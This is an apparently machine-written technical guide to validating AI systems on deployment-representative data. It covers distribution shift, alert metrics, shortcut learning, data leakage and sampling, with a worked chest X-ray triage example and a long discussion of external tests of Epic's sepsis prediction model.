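# Validating AI Systems on Data That Represent Their Deployment

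## What a test score measures

Validating an AI system means gathering evidence that it does its intended job for the people and conditions it will encounter in use. Most developers begin with a narrower test, in which they hold back part of the data they collected to build the system, run the finished system on that part, and report how often it gave the right answer. This score measures performance on data like the developers' own. When a hospital, bank or software company uses the system, the cases can differ from those data, and the system's accuracy, fairness between groups of people, and robustness (how well it holds up in unusual conditions) may change as a result.

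The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that build or use AI. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000:2015, an international standard on quality management. Validation is confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". The same standard, as quoted in the *verification* entry of NIST's online glossary, defines verification as confirmation only "that specified requirements have been fulfilled", which means checking the system against its specification rather than its use.

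In an invented example, a teaching hospital builds a triage system for chest X-rays. The system scores each new image for how likely the patient is to have a serious lung condition. When the score passes a fixed level, called the operating threshold, the system raises an alert and a radiologist reads that image first. The hospital then supplies the system to a group of community clinics. To verify the system, engineers might check that it accepts the agreed image format, returns a score within ten seconds and reaches the contract's accuracy figure on an agreed file of images. To validate it for the clinics, someone has to find out whether it identifies the right patients there, when the clinics' staff use it with the clinics' scanners. The system could pass every verification check and still fail validation if whoever wrote the specification considered only the hospital.

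Verification and validation may therefore fall to different people. According to NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard on AI testing, a software provider can have a system verified against a client's specification, but validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the needs of the organisation that will run the system. A model's developer seldom knows how resellers and end users will apply it, while end users know this but lack the developer's technical insight. So a clinic cannot rely on a vendor's test report alone if the vendor has never studied the clinic, whether or not the law requires the clinic to test. The two terms are not yet settled, and NIST was still asking readers how to define them for AI in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until October 2026.

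### Training, tuning and test data

The development data are all the data used to build, tune and first test a system. Developers commonly divide them into three parts. An algorithm uses the training data to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the correct answers. Developers use the tuning data to compare versions of the model and choose settings such as the operating threshold. (Many engineers call this part the "validation set", but this is not validation in the ISO sense.) Developers keep the third part, the development test set, out of both steps. A model can closely fit its training examples, including their accidental patterns, and the version that scores best out of twenty on the tuning data owes some of its lead to luck, so only cases that played no part in building the model give a fair score.

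Developers usually split the data into training and test sets at random. If the hospital shuffles 50,000 archived images and puts every fifth one in the test set, the two sets will have nearly the same mix of scanners, wards, ages and diseases, and their correct answers will come from the same radiologists. The score then estimates how the system would do on more images from the same archive. Any quirk of the archive will appear in both sets, so relying on it won't lower a model's score.

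*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online machine-learning textbook, describes a case that some of the textbook's authors met in their own work. A start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it compared patients' blood with samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, exercise, diet and drinking, all unrelated to the disease. Testing on a random split of the data would have given the same near-perfect result, because theaining and test sets would both have contained students and patients. The chapter also describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars whose developers added training images from a game engine. It did well on test images from that engine but failed badly in a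 real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned the texture.

Both are anecdotes without figures. Saria and Subbaswamy's *Tutorial* (2019) on safe machine learning cites a case from the research literature that closely resembles the invented one. A model trained at one hospital to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays performed significantly worse when researchers evaluated it at two other hospital networks.

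### Expected loss in development and in use

Some notation lets us describe the gap exactly. Let x be an input, such as an image, and y its correct answer. A distribution assigns a probability to each possible pair (x, y). Let P be the distribution behind the development data and Q the distribution in the deployment setting, meaning the people, inputs, equipment, users, workflow and period in which the system will work. The system is a fixed function f that maps x to an output f(x), and a loss L(f(x), y) measures how bad that output is when the correct answer is y. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, though a hospital might count a missed case as ten times worse than a false alarm.

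*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the textbook to which the chapter on shift belongs, defines risk as the expected loss over the whole population. With two populations there are two risks:

R(P) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P

R(Q) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from Q

Here E stands for the average over all possible draws. Nobody can compute either risk directly. What the developers compute is an average over the n cases in the development test set:

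test score = (1/n) × [ L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Each of those cases is a random draw from P, so the score is an estimate of R(P), and it settles on R(P) as n grows. For the score to estimate R(Q) as well, a further condition has to hold. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of the field, state it as the "no-shift" condition: inputs occur with the same frequencies in both settings, and the link from input to answer is the same. Where that fails, the error in using the test score as a forecast has two parts:

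test score − R(Q) = [ test score − R(P) ] + [ R(P) − R(Q) ]

The left bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows. The right bracket does not contain n, so another million images from the teaching hospital would not change it. It can be positive or negative, since a deployment setting may be easier than the development data.

Confidence intervals account only for sampling error. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples. If the X-ray system is right on 93.5% of 2,000 test images, the interval runs from about 92.4% to 94.6%. The interval estimates accuracy on further images from the hospital. Accuracy at the clinics could be 86% even if the interval was calculated correctly.

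Tests of language models raise the same problem in another form. Evaluators usually score a model on a benchmark, a fixed list of questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a statistical publication of February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly those questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST statisticians analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they allow for the possibility that the benchmark could have contained other questions, and some pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy do not differ significantly in generalized accuracy. Even the wider interval describes performance only on P, here the questions like those in the benchmark, and the people who use the model may ask quite different ones.

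Developers report R(P) when buyers need R(Q), partly because they already have the correct answers for cases from P. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a paper on evaluating a fixed model in a new population, aims to estimate R(Q), which it calls "target risk", in a setting where correct answers exist for only some cases in the source population and none in the target. Evaluators can sometimes estimate R(Q) by reweighting the cases they have. The more direct remedy is to use deployment-representative data, which are cases drawn from the deployment setting, or weighted to match it, so that the average over them estimates R(Q). NIST makes a similar general recommendation that accuracy figures always come with realistic test sets representative of the conditions of expected use. NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook that accompanies the framework, also recommends documenting how the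 measurement setting differs from the deployment environment.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. Without some assumption about how the two are related, development data are no guide to performance in deployment. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but their labels are swapped. Nobody could detect the change from the new pictures alone, and a previously perfect classifier would now be wrong every time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes the theory of shift as a way to state, test and exploit assumptions, rather than as a way to find a method that works under every shift.

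The usual assumptions about distribution shift come from factoring the distribution. The probability of a pair (x, y) equals the probability of the input times the probability of the answer given that input, P(x) × P(y | x). It also equals the probability of the answer times the probability of the input given that answer, P(y) × P(x | y). Each kind of shift is defined by which factor changes.

In **covariate shift**, how often each input occurs, P(x), changes, while the relationship between input and correct answer, P(y | x), stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to sort cartoons of them. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the input is unlike the photographs used in training.

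In **label shift**, the frequency of each correct answer, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs with that answer, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, during an influenza epidemic a larger share of a doctor's patients have influenza, but their symptoms are the same as those of influenza patients at other times. Assuming label shift suits problems in which the answer causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.

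In **concept shift**, the distribution of labels given inputs, P(y | x), changes. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation system that picks the right word for one region can be wrong in another, even when the input sentence is the same. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time, so the correct label for a patient with the same symptoms can change too.

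An evaluator can use these categories to decide which old evidence is still good. Under covariate shift, the recorded answers remain correct, but the mix of cases is wrong. Under concept shift, the recorded answers may be wrong for the new setting, so someone has to collect new ones. Authors do not all define the categories in the same way. Tamang and colleagues count the arrival of a class the model has never had to name, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, as concept or semantic shift.

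Real settings also mix these kinds of shift. In the X-ray example, fewer patients at the clinics than at the hospital have the lung condition, and more of the clinics' images come from portable scanners. Across all images, the lower prevalence makes the same faint shadow less likely to be disease. This changes P(y | x), so the shift is not pure covariate shift. The new scanner mix changes how diseased lungs look on the images. This changes P(x | y), so it is not pure label shift either. Within each scanner type, however, the example assumes only label shift.

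### Metrics for a system that raises alerts

A single error rate combines missed cases and false alarms. To separate them, an evaluator first needs a reference standard, which is the procedure for determining the correct answer for each test case. For the X-rays, it might be the reading that two radiologists agree on. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition for which the system raises an alert. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition for which it raises no alert.

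A radiologist who receives an alert needs to reason in the other direction, from the alert to the patient. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on sensitivity and specificity and also on prevalence, the share of cases that truly have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [ sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) ]

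The numerator represents correct alerts, and the second term of the denominator represents false ones. When the condition is rare, the healthy group is so large that even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alerts than there are true cases.

Two further measures use the scores directly, before a threshold turns them into alerts. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on prevalence, so under pure label shift it stays the same no matter how many alerts become false. A high AUC therefore does not guarantee that most alerts are correct.

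A system is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 30% of the images it scores at 30% show the condition. Label shift disrupts calibration. Suppose the X-ray scores are well calibrated at the hospital, where prevalence is 20%, and the system moves to a place where prevalence is 2% and nothing else differs. The odds of disease at every score are then about twelve times lower, so an image with a score of 50% has only a 7.5% chance of showing the condition.

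### The X-ray system at the hospital and at the clinics

In the invented example, sensitivity and specificity are both 95% on fixed scanners, the large units in a radiology department, and both 80% on portable ones. Fixed scanners produced 90% of the images in the development test set. Overall, then, each rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%.

At the clinics portable scanners produce 60% of the images, and each rate becomes

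0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% = 86%.

Prevalence is 20% in the development test set and 2% at the clinics. The table applies these figures to sets of 10,000 images. Its middle row is a hypothetical step that changes the prevalence but keeps the same scanners.

| Setting | Patients with the condition | Sensitivity and specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
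| Hospital test set | 2,000 | 93.5% | 1,870 | 520 | 78% |
| Clinic prevalence, hospital scanner mix | 200 | 93.5% | 187 | 637 | 23% |
| Clinic prevalence, clinic scanner mix | 200 | 86% | 172 | 1,372 | 11% |

In the top row, the system correctly flags 93.5% of the 2,000 patients with the condition, or 1,870, and wrongly flags 6.5% of the 8,000 without it, or 520, so 1,870 of its 2,390 alerts are correct. In the bottom row, it correctly flags 172 of the 200 patients with the condition and wrongly flags 14% of the 9,800 without it, or 1,372. A clinic radiologist would open about nine urgent images to find one true case, whereas someone relying on the hospital's figures would expect nearly four in five to be true cases. The system would also miss 28 of the 200 patients with the condition, compared with 13 under the hospital's mix of scanners.

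The clinics' lower prevalence causes most of the drop in the share of alerts that are correct. With the clinics' scanners and the hospital's prevalence, 61% of alerts would still be correct. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this effect. Because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal here, accuracy is 93.5% in both the top and middle rows, while the positive predictive value falls from 78% to 23%. A system that never raised an alert would be right on 98% of clinic images.

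The arithmetic assumes that each scanner type keeps its own sensitivity and specificity at the clinics, and that prevalence is equal across scanner types. The second assumption is often doubtful in a hospital, where staff take portable scanners to patients too ill to move. Suppose half the test-set patients imaged on portable scanners had the condition, with overall prevalence still 20%. Portable scanners, on which the system performs worse, would then supply a quarter of the diseased cases but only a tenth of the images. Sensitivity would fall to 91.3% and specificity rise to 94.1%, with no change in the system or in the number of images from either scanner type. To forecast the clinics' figures properly, the evaluator needs both the prevalence and the number of images for each scanner type.

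## Why performance changes between development and use

In the X-ray example, the reasons for the drop at the clinics are known in advance. In practice, an evaluator has to use the results to infer why a score fell, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a new threshold will not repair a model that learned the wrong pattern. Five causes are common, and each leaves a sign to look for.

### A different mix of cases

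When hard kinds of cases become more common, as portable images did in the X-ray example, a system's overall performance can fall even if it does as well as before on every kind of case.

When only the mix of cases has changed, results agree within each stratum (a defined slice of cases, such as those from one scanner type) and differ only in total. To check this, the evaluator weights the hospital's result for each stratum by that stratum's share of the clinics' cases. For the X-ray system, this gives 86%. If the clinics also measure 86%, the mix of scanners is enough to explain the drop, but if they measure 78%, something else is contributing to it too.

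The check covers only recorded traits. For example, clinic patients might come in at an earlier stage of disease, with fainter shadows on their images. If neither site recorded the stage, results would differ between the sites within each scanner type, even though the cause was still the mix of patients.

### A different correct answer, or a different moment

Test scores also depend on the reference standard, the rule used to decide which patients are ill. Suppose the hospital counts patients as ill when two radiologists agree on the image, while the clinics count them as ill when a doctor enters a diagnosis code within a month. Some patients will count as ill under only one of these rules. To isolate the effect, an evaluator can score the same outputs for the same patients by both rules, so that any difference comes from the definition.

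Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a model made by Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, under different definitions of sepsis. Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors still debate its definition, and US hospitals use several. Across the same 198,494 hospital visits, the model's AUC was 0.94 under the rules for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the international consensus definition (Sepsis-3) and 0.85 under the rules for public health surveillance. The number of visits that counted as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A hospital that measured an AUC of 0.85 and read that another had measured 0.94 might conclude that the model had failed to transfer, when only the definition of sepsis differed.

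The measured performance of any system that makes predictions depends on when those predictions are made. A sepsis model may rescore a patient every 15 minutes for days, and the evaluator has to decide which scores count. Late scores are easier to get right because the illness is already evident in the record, but they are less useful. If the AUC falls when the evaluator counts only earlier scores, that is a sign of a timing problem.

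### Shortcuts that hold only at the development site

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the correct answer in the development data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. If the teaching hospital keeps its portable scanners for the sickest patients, the X-ray model could gain accuracy by recognising images from portable scanners. At the clinics, where most images come from such scanners, the same shortcut would cause many false alerts.

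In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues showed how strong such a pattern can be, using 158,323 X-rays from three US hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, against about 1% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and at Indiana University. A neural network correctly identified which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. A pneumonia model trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861.

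Pooling data from several sites does not stop a model from using the site as a shortcut if the sites differ in prevalence. An evaluator can check for this by computing the AUC within each site as well as across all of them. If the pooled AUC is well above the separate ones, the model is partly ranking patients by hospital. Testing at a site that supplied no training data is a stronger check, but it may miss a shortcut that also works there. In two of Zech and colleagues' five comparisons, the model did not do significantly worse at the outside hospital.

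The problem returned during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers collected X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from separate sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), found that the resulting models relied on features unrelated to the disease. The models looked accurate in their developers' tests but failed at new hospitals.

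### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage gives a model information during development that it will not have in use. It raises the development score, so performance seems to fall later even if the deployment setting is no harder.

Leakage commonly occurs because developers split the data by image instead of by patient. Suppose some patients in the teaching hospital's archive have five X-rays each, and the developers put a random fifth of all images in the test set. If one of a patient's images lands in the test set, the chance that the other four do too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The model has therefore almost always trained on another image of the same patient, and it can match the ribs or a pacemaker and repeat the answer. Developers can detect this by splitting the data again by patient, retraining the model and checking whether the score drops. Enlarging the test set won't help, because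 the added images have the same problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), collected reports of leakage from 17 research fields, affecting 294 papers.

Information can also leak through an input that reveals the answer. If a model that predicts infection takes antibiotic orders as an input, it can score well by relying on diagnoses that doctors have already made. A random split will not expose this leak. The evaluator has to remove the input, or count only the predictions made before it entered the record.

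### Repeated tuning against one test set

Developers who score many versions of a system on the test set and keep the best are using the test set for tuning. Suppose twenty versions of the X-ray system all have a true accuracy of 93.5%. On 2,000 test images, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.55 percentage points. If these chance differences were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 94.5% on average. On only 300 images, it would score about 96%. In practice, the best score overstates accuracy by less than this, because versions of one system tend to fail on the same images.

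Revealing this cause requires collecting new test cases in the same way from the same source. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose test images researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They gathered 10,000 new photographs by following the original procedure, and accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on these than on the original test images.

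Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new test set because its photographs were slightly harder. If the drop had come from researchers repeatedly tuning their models to the old test images, gains on the old set should have shrunk or vanished on the new one. But models with higher old scores also had higher new scores, and each extra point on the old set came with slightly more than a point on the new.

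Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later traced most of that difficulty to a statistical error, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). The builders of the new set had matched it to the old one by how often human workers agreed that a photograph fitted its label. With only a few workers per photograph, that measure was noisy, so some photographs scored well by chance and were harder than their scores suggested. After correction for this error, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Even a careful attempt to copy a data source had therefore produced a different mix of cases, which lowered accuracy more than years of test-set reuse did. But ImageNet's test set is large, and a clinical test set of a few hundred patients gives much less protection against the effects of reuse.

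### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's first sepsis model shows how several of these causes can combine. It is a logistic regression that adds up weighted facts from a patient's record and turns the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals then adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

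*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It caught the other 843, so about 12% of its alerts were correct, and clinicians would have to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

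A difference in sepsis prevalence could not by itself have lowered the AUC. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, pointed to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had counted patients as septic if their hospital billed for sepsis, and billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. It had also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would notice and when.

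The Michigan team instead identified sepsis by clinical criteria, such as signs of organ dysfunction, and judged the model on its scores before patients met those criteria. A patient whose sepsis clinicians overlooked therefore counted as a case, and the model got no credit for a high score after onset. In Singh's view, the two sides had measured different things and Epic's measure was not the one that mattered to patients, though Singh did not accuse Epic of a miscalculation.

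Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, which studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The team then evaluated the same model on the same hospitalizations with three different cut-offs.

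| Scores counted | AUC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Changing only the cut-off lowers the AUC from 0.87 to 0.62, a larger difference than that between Epic's figures and the Michigan result. With the strictest cut-off, the model ranked patients no better than chance. About 5% of its alerts were correct, the same as the share of all the hospitalizations that involved sepsis, so clinicians learned almost nothing from an alert.

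Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, and Kamran and colleagues suspect that it was largely picking up clinicians' suspicions. The drop to 0.47 could also have occurred because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay. To separate the two explanations, the team built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Much of the decline in Epic's model may therefore reflect sparse early records, and leakage is a likely cause of the rest.

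### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital must do before use. It said they had picked a low threshold that would suit a rapid response team, while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one with fewer false alarms. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

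The AUC uses no threshold, so the argument about thresholds does not apply to it. Kamran and colleagues note that a committee at the Michigan hospital had chosen the threshold of 6 for live alerts, and that Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many cases as it did at 6. EHRIntelligence described a study in which thresholds of 8 to 10 were more accurate overall but missed more cases. Clinicians in that study had typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before the score got that high.

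The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which is a better point in Epic's favour. But to reach them, the hospital would have had to handle 6,971 flagged hospitalizations, or about 38 for each such patient.

Tuning can also mean refitting a model to local data. The first version's weights were fixed, so hospitals could not refit it, but in 2022 Epic released a second version that they can. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had refitted the second version to its own patients. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the first version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With only the scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis, the second version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The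 alerts were live, though, so they may have prompted some of the orders used to define sepsis cases.

These results show that Epic improved the model, but they don't show that local tuning was the reason, because Epic had also changed the type of model and replaced the old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version without refitting at three Boston-area hospitals and found an AUC of 0.86, which is within the range for the refitted versions (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). The comparison is rough because the patients differed, but it suggests that the redesign accounts for much of the improvement.

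The same study shows that performance still depends on whether whole stays or individual predictions are scored. The 0.86 comes from judging each stay by its highest score, as most studies of these models do. When Tuttle and colleagues instead judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a smaller drop with refitted versions, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over twelve hours, although the two teams averaged their results differently. Late information also still helps the second version. Its AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only the scores before the first lactate order.

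Epic was right that each hospital needs its own threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second version needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Even with thresholds set this way, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct across the four health systems.

According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis model in August 2025. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a review of outside tests in which the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65. Epic responded that those tests were mostly of its first-generation models, and that it advises customers to validate models locally.

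### Hospitals where the model does worse

Results also vary between hospitals that run the same version of a model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more patients with cancer. These traits tend to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects.

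The researchers attribute this to sepsis being harder to distinguish among very sick patients, many of whom have abnormal readings without having sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one health system. Under Sepsis-3 and an eight-hour window, the second version's AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared how clinical variables relate to sepsis across nine services at a single institution. In the emergency department, 95% of the variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. These percentages depend partly on how many patients each department had, but lactate was the only variable consistently associated with sepsis across all nine services. The machine-learning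 models maintained their performance across departments better than fixed-rule scores did.

A model's AUC can rise when the model moves from a teaching hospital to community sites. The share of its alerts that are correct may fall at the same time, because the condition is rarer there.

### Sepsis Watch at four community sites

Sepsis Watch, a neural network developed at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, kept its accuracy when tested in another health system. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, tested it on 205,005 visits to the four emergency departments of a community health system in Ohio, using data recorded at least four years after the training data. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

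The team also reported the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is roughly the average precision (positive predictive value) as the threshold is lowered until recall (sensitivity) reaches 100%. Random scoring would give an area equal to the prevalence, which was 3.4% across the four sites. Sepsis Watch's area ranged from 0.177 to 0.252. That is well above chance, and the overall figure of 0.24 was close to the 0.257 measured at Duke. But with thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, only 16% to 24% of alerts were correct. The department with the highest AUC, 0.960, had the lowest precision-recall area, 0.177.

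Some of this stability may come from the design of the test. Valan and colleagues used the developers' existing definition of sepsis, so what counted as sepsis stayed the same across sites, whereas it had changed for Epic's first model. All four sites were emergency departments, where Epic's second version also does best. The definition also requires a blood culture order, so a patient whose sepsis no clinician suspected could not count as a missed case. The AUCs of 0.92 for Sepsis Watch and 0.63 for Epic's first model therefore measure performance on different tasks, and a hospital choosing between them would have to run both on its own patients under one definition.

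## Defining the deployment setting and drawing a sample from it

Epic and the Michigan researchers got different figures for the same sepsis model partly because they defined sepsis differently and counted different scores. Evaluators can prevent such disputes by writing down what the system should achieve, and for whom, before they collect cases. This statement then determines which cases to sample, how many, and who should label them.

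### The written claim and the comparison table

A validation claim names the population, inputs, equipment, users, decision, operating threshold and period, and the result that would count as a pass. For the X-ray system, the clinics might write:

> In 2027, adults will have chest X-rays at the community clinics on the fixed and portable scanners now used there. Version 2.1 of the triage system, at the threshold the hospital chose, will raise an alert for at least 75% of those with the lung condition, and at least 8% of its alerts will be correct. The clinics' radiologist will use the alerts only to decide which images to read first. The system passes if the 95% confidence interval for each figure lies entirely above its minimum.

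The minimums depend on how the clinics will use the system. The radiologist reads every image by the next day, so a missed case means a delay, and the clinics can accept missing one in four. They could not if the system replaced the radiologist. At the 8% minimum, the system marks 12 or 13 images as urgent for each true case, which is as many as the radiologist has time for. The clinics should set both minimums before they see any results, because afterwards anyone who wants the system will be tempted to call its score good enough. NIST's playbook likewise advises organisations to define acceptable limits and plan what to do if a system goes beyond them.

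Reviewers of published accuracy studies take a similar first step under QUADAS-3, an assessment tool outlined by the University of Bristol and published in February 2026. They define the ideal trial for their question before they judge any real study. For the clinics, the ideal trial might give every patient a CT scan, which shows the lungs in far more detail than an X-ray. Nobody would run it, because of the cost and the radiation, but describing it shows what is lost by using a cheaper test.

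Next, the evaluator compares the development data with the deployment setting, line by line.

| | Development (teaching hospital) | Deployment (community clinics) | Consequence for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Mostly inpatients and emergency patients; 20% have the condition | Outpatients sent by family doctors; 2% have it | Finding enough cases takes thousands of patients |
| Inputs | An archive from which staff had removed blurred images | Every image the scanners produce | Keep the blurred images |
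| Equipment | 90% fixed scanners, 10% portable | 40% fixed, 60% portable | Report results for each type |
| Users | Several radiologists on site | One radiologist working remotely | Stored images cannot test this; a trial with users can |
| Decision | Read flagged images first, the rest within hours | Read flagged images first, the rest by the next day | A missed case waits longer |
| Operating threshold | Chosen on the hospital's tuning data | The same value | Lock it before the test |
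| Reference standard | Two hospital radiologists agree on the image | Two radiologists agree, or a doctor confirms the disease within three months | Label the clinic images by the clinics' rule |
| Period | 2020 to 2024 | 2027 | Use the latest year with complete follow-up, September 2025 to August 2026 |

A reader judging someone else's validation can look for the same information in the study report. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added 18 new or modified items to an older reporting checklist. Researchers following it state whether their data have the distribution of disease expected in the intended population, and how an external test set differs from the training data. If a report leaves these out, a buyer cannot tell which setting its figures apply to.

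### Choosing the cases

The sampling frame is the list from which the evaluator picks cases. For the clinics, it is the log of all 24,000 adults for whom a doctor requested a chest X-ray in the test year. (If a patient had several, the evaluator can take the first, since repeat images of one person are not independent cases.)

A carefully drawn sample can still misrepresent the deployment setting if it comes from the wrong population. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested a product at four teaching hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. They took eligible patients consecutively, but patients were eligible only if they had also had a chest CT within two weeks, and doctors tend to order CT when they suspect something serious. Of the 940 patients, 441 (47%) had at least one of the seven target findings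 visible on the X-ray. Basar and colleagues acknowledge that the share of correct alerts in such a group may not hold for routine X-rays.

With the right list, the simplest method is a consecutive sample, which takes every eligible patient from a start date until the sample is full. Because nobody chooses the patients, nobody can leave out difficult cases. But at 2,000 patients a month, a sample of 9,300 would cover less than five months, and if it ran from April to August it would miss the winter's influenza and pneumonia. A simple random sample gives every patient on the list the same chance of selection. Drawing 9,300 patients at random from the whole year requires the same amount of labelling and covers every season, but it needs a complete list, so it suits stored images better than live collection.

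A stratified sample fixes the number of patients from each stratum, for example 4,650 from each type of scanner. This guarantees enough cases from a small stratum and helps when comparing groups of patients. Because the sample no longer has the clinics' mix of patients, the evaluator has to weight the strata to get overall figures.

A convenience sample takes whatever cases are easiest to get. It is good enough to check that the software runs or to find gross faults, but nobody knows how the patients it leaves out differ from those it includes. In most of the studies reviewed in *The effectiveness of ultrasound in the detection of fractures in adults*, patients could join only if a researcher or sonographer was present when they arrived. This rule could leave out patients who come at night, whose injuries may be different.

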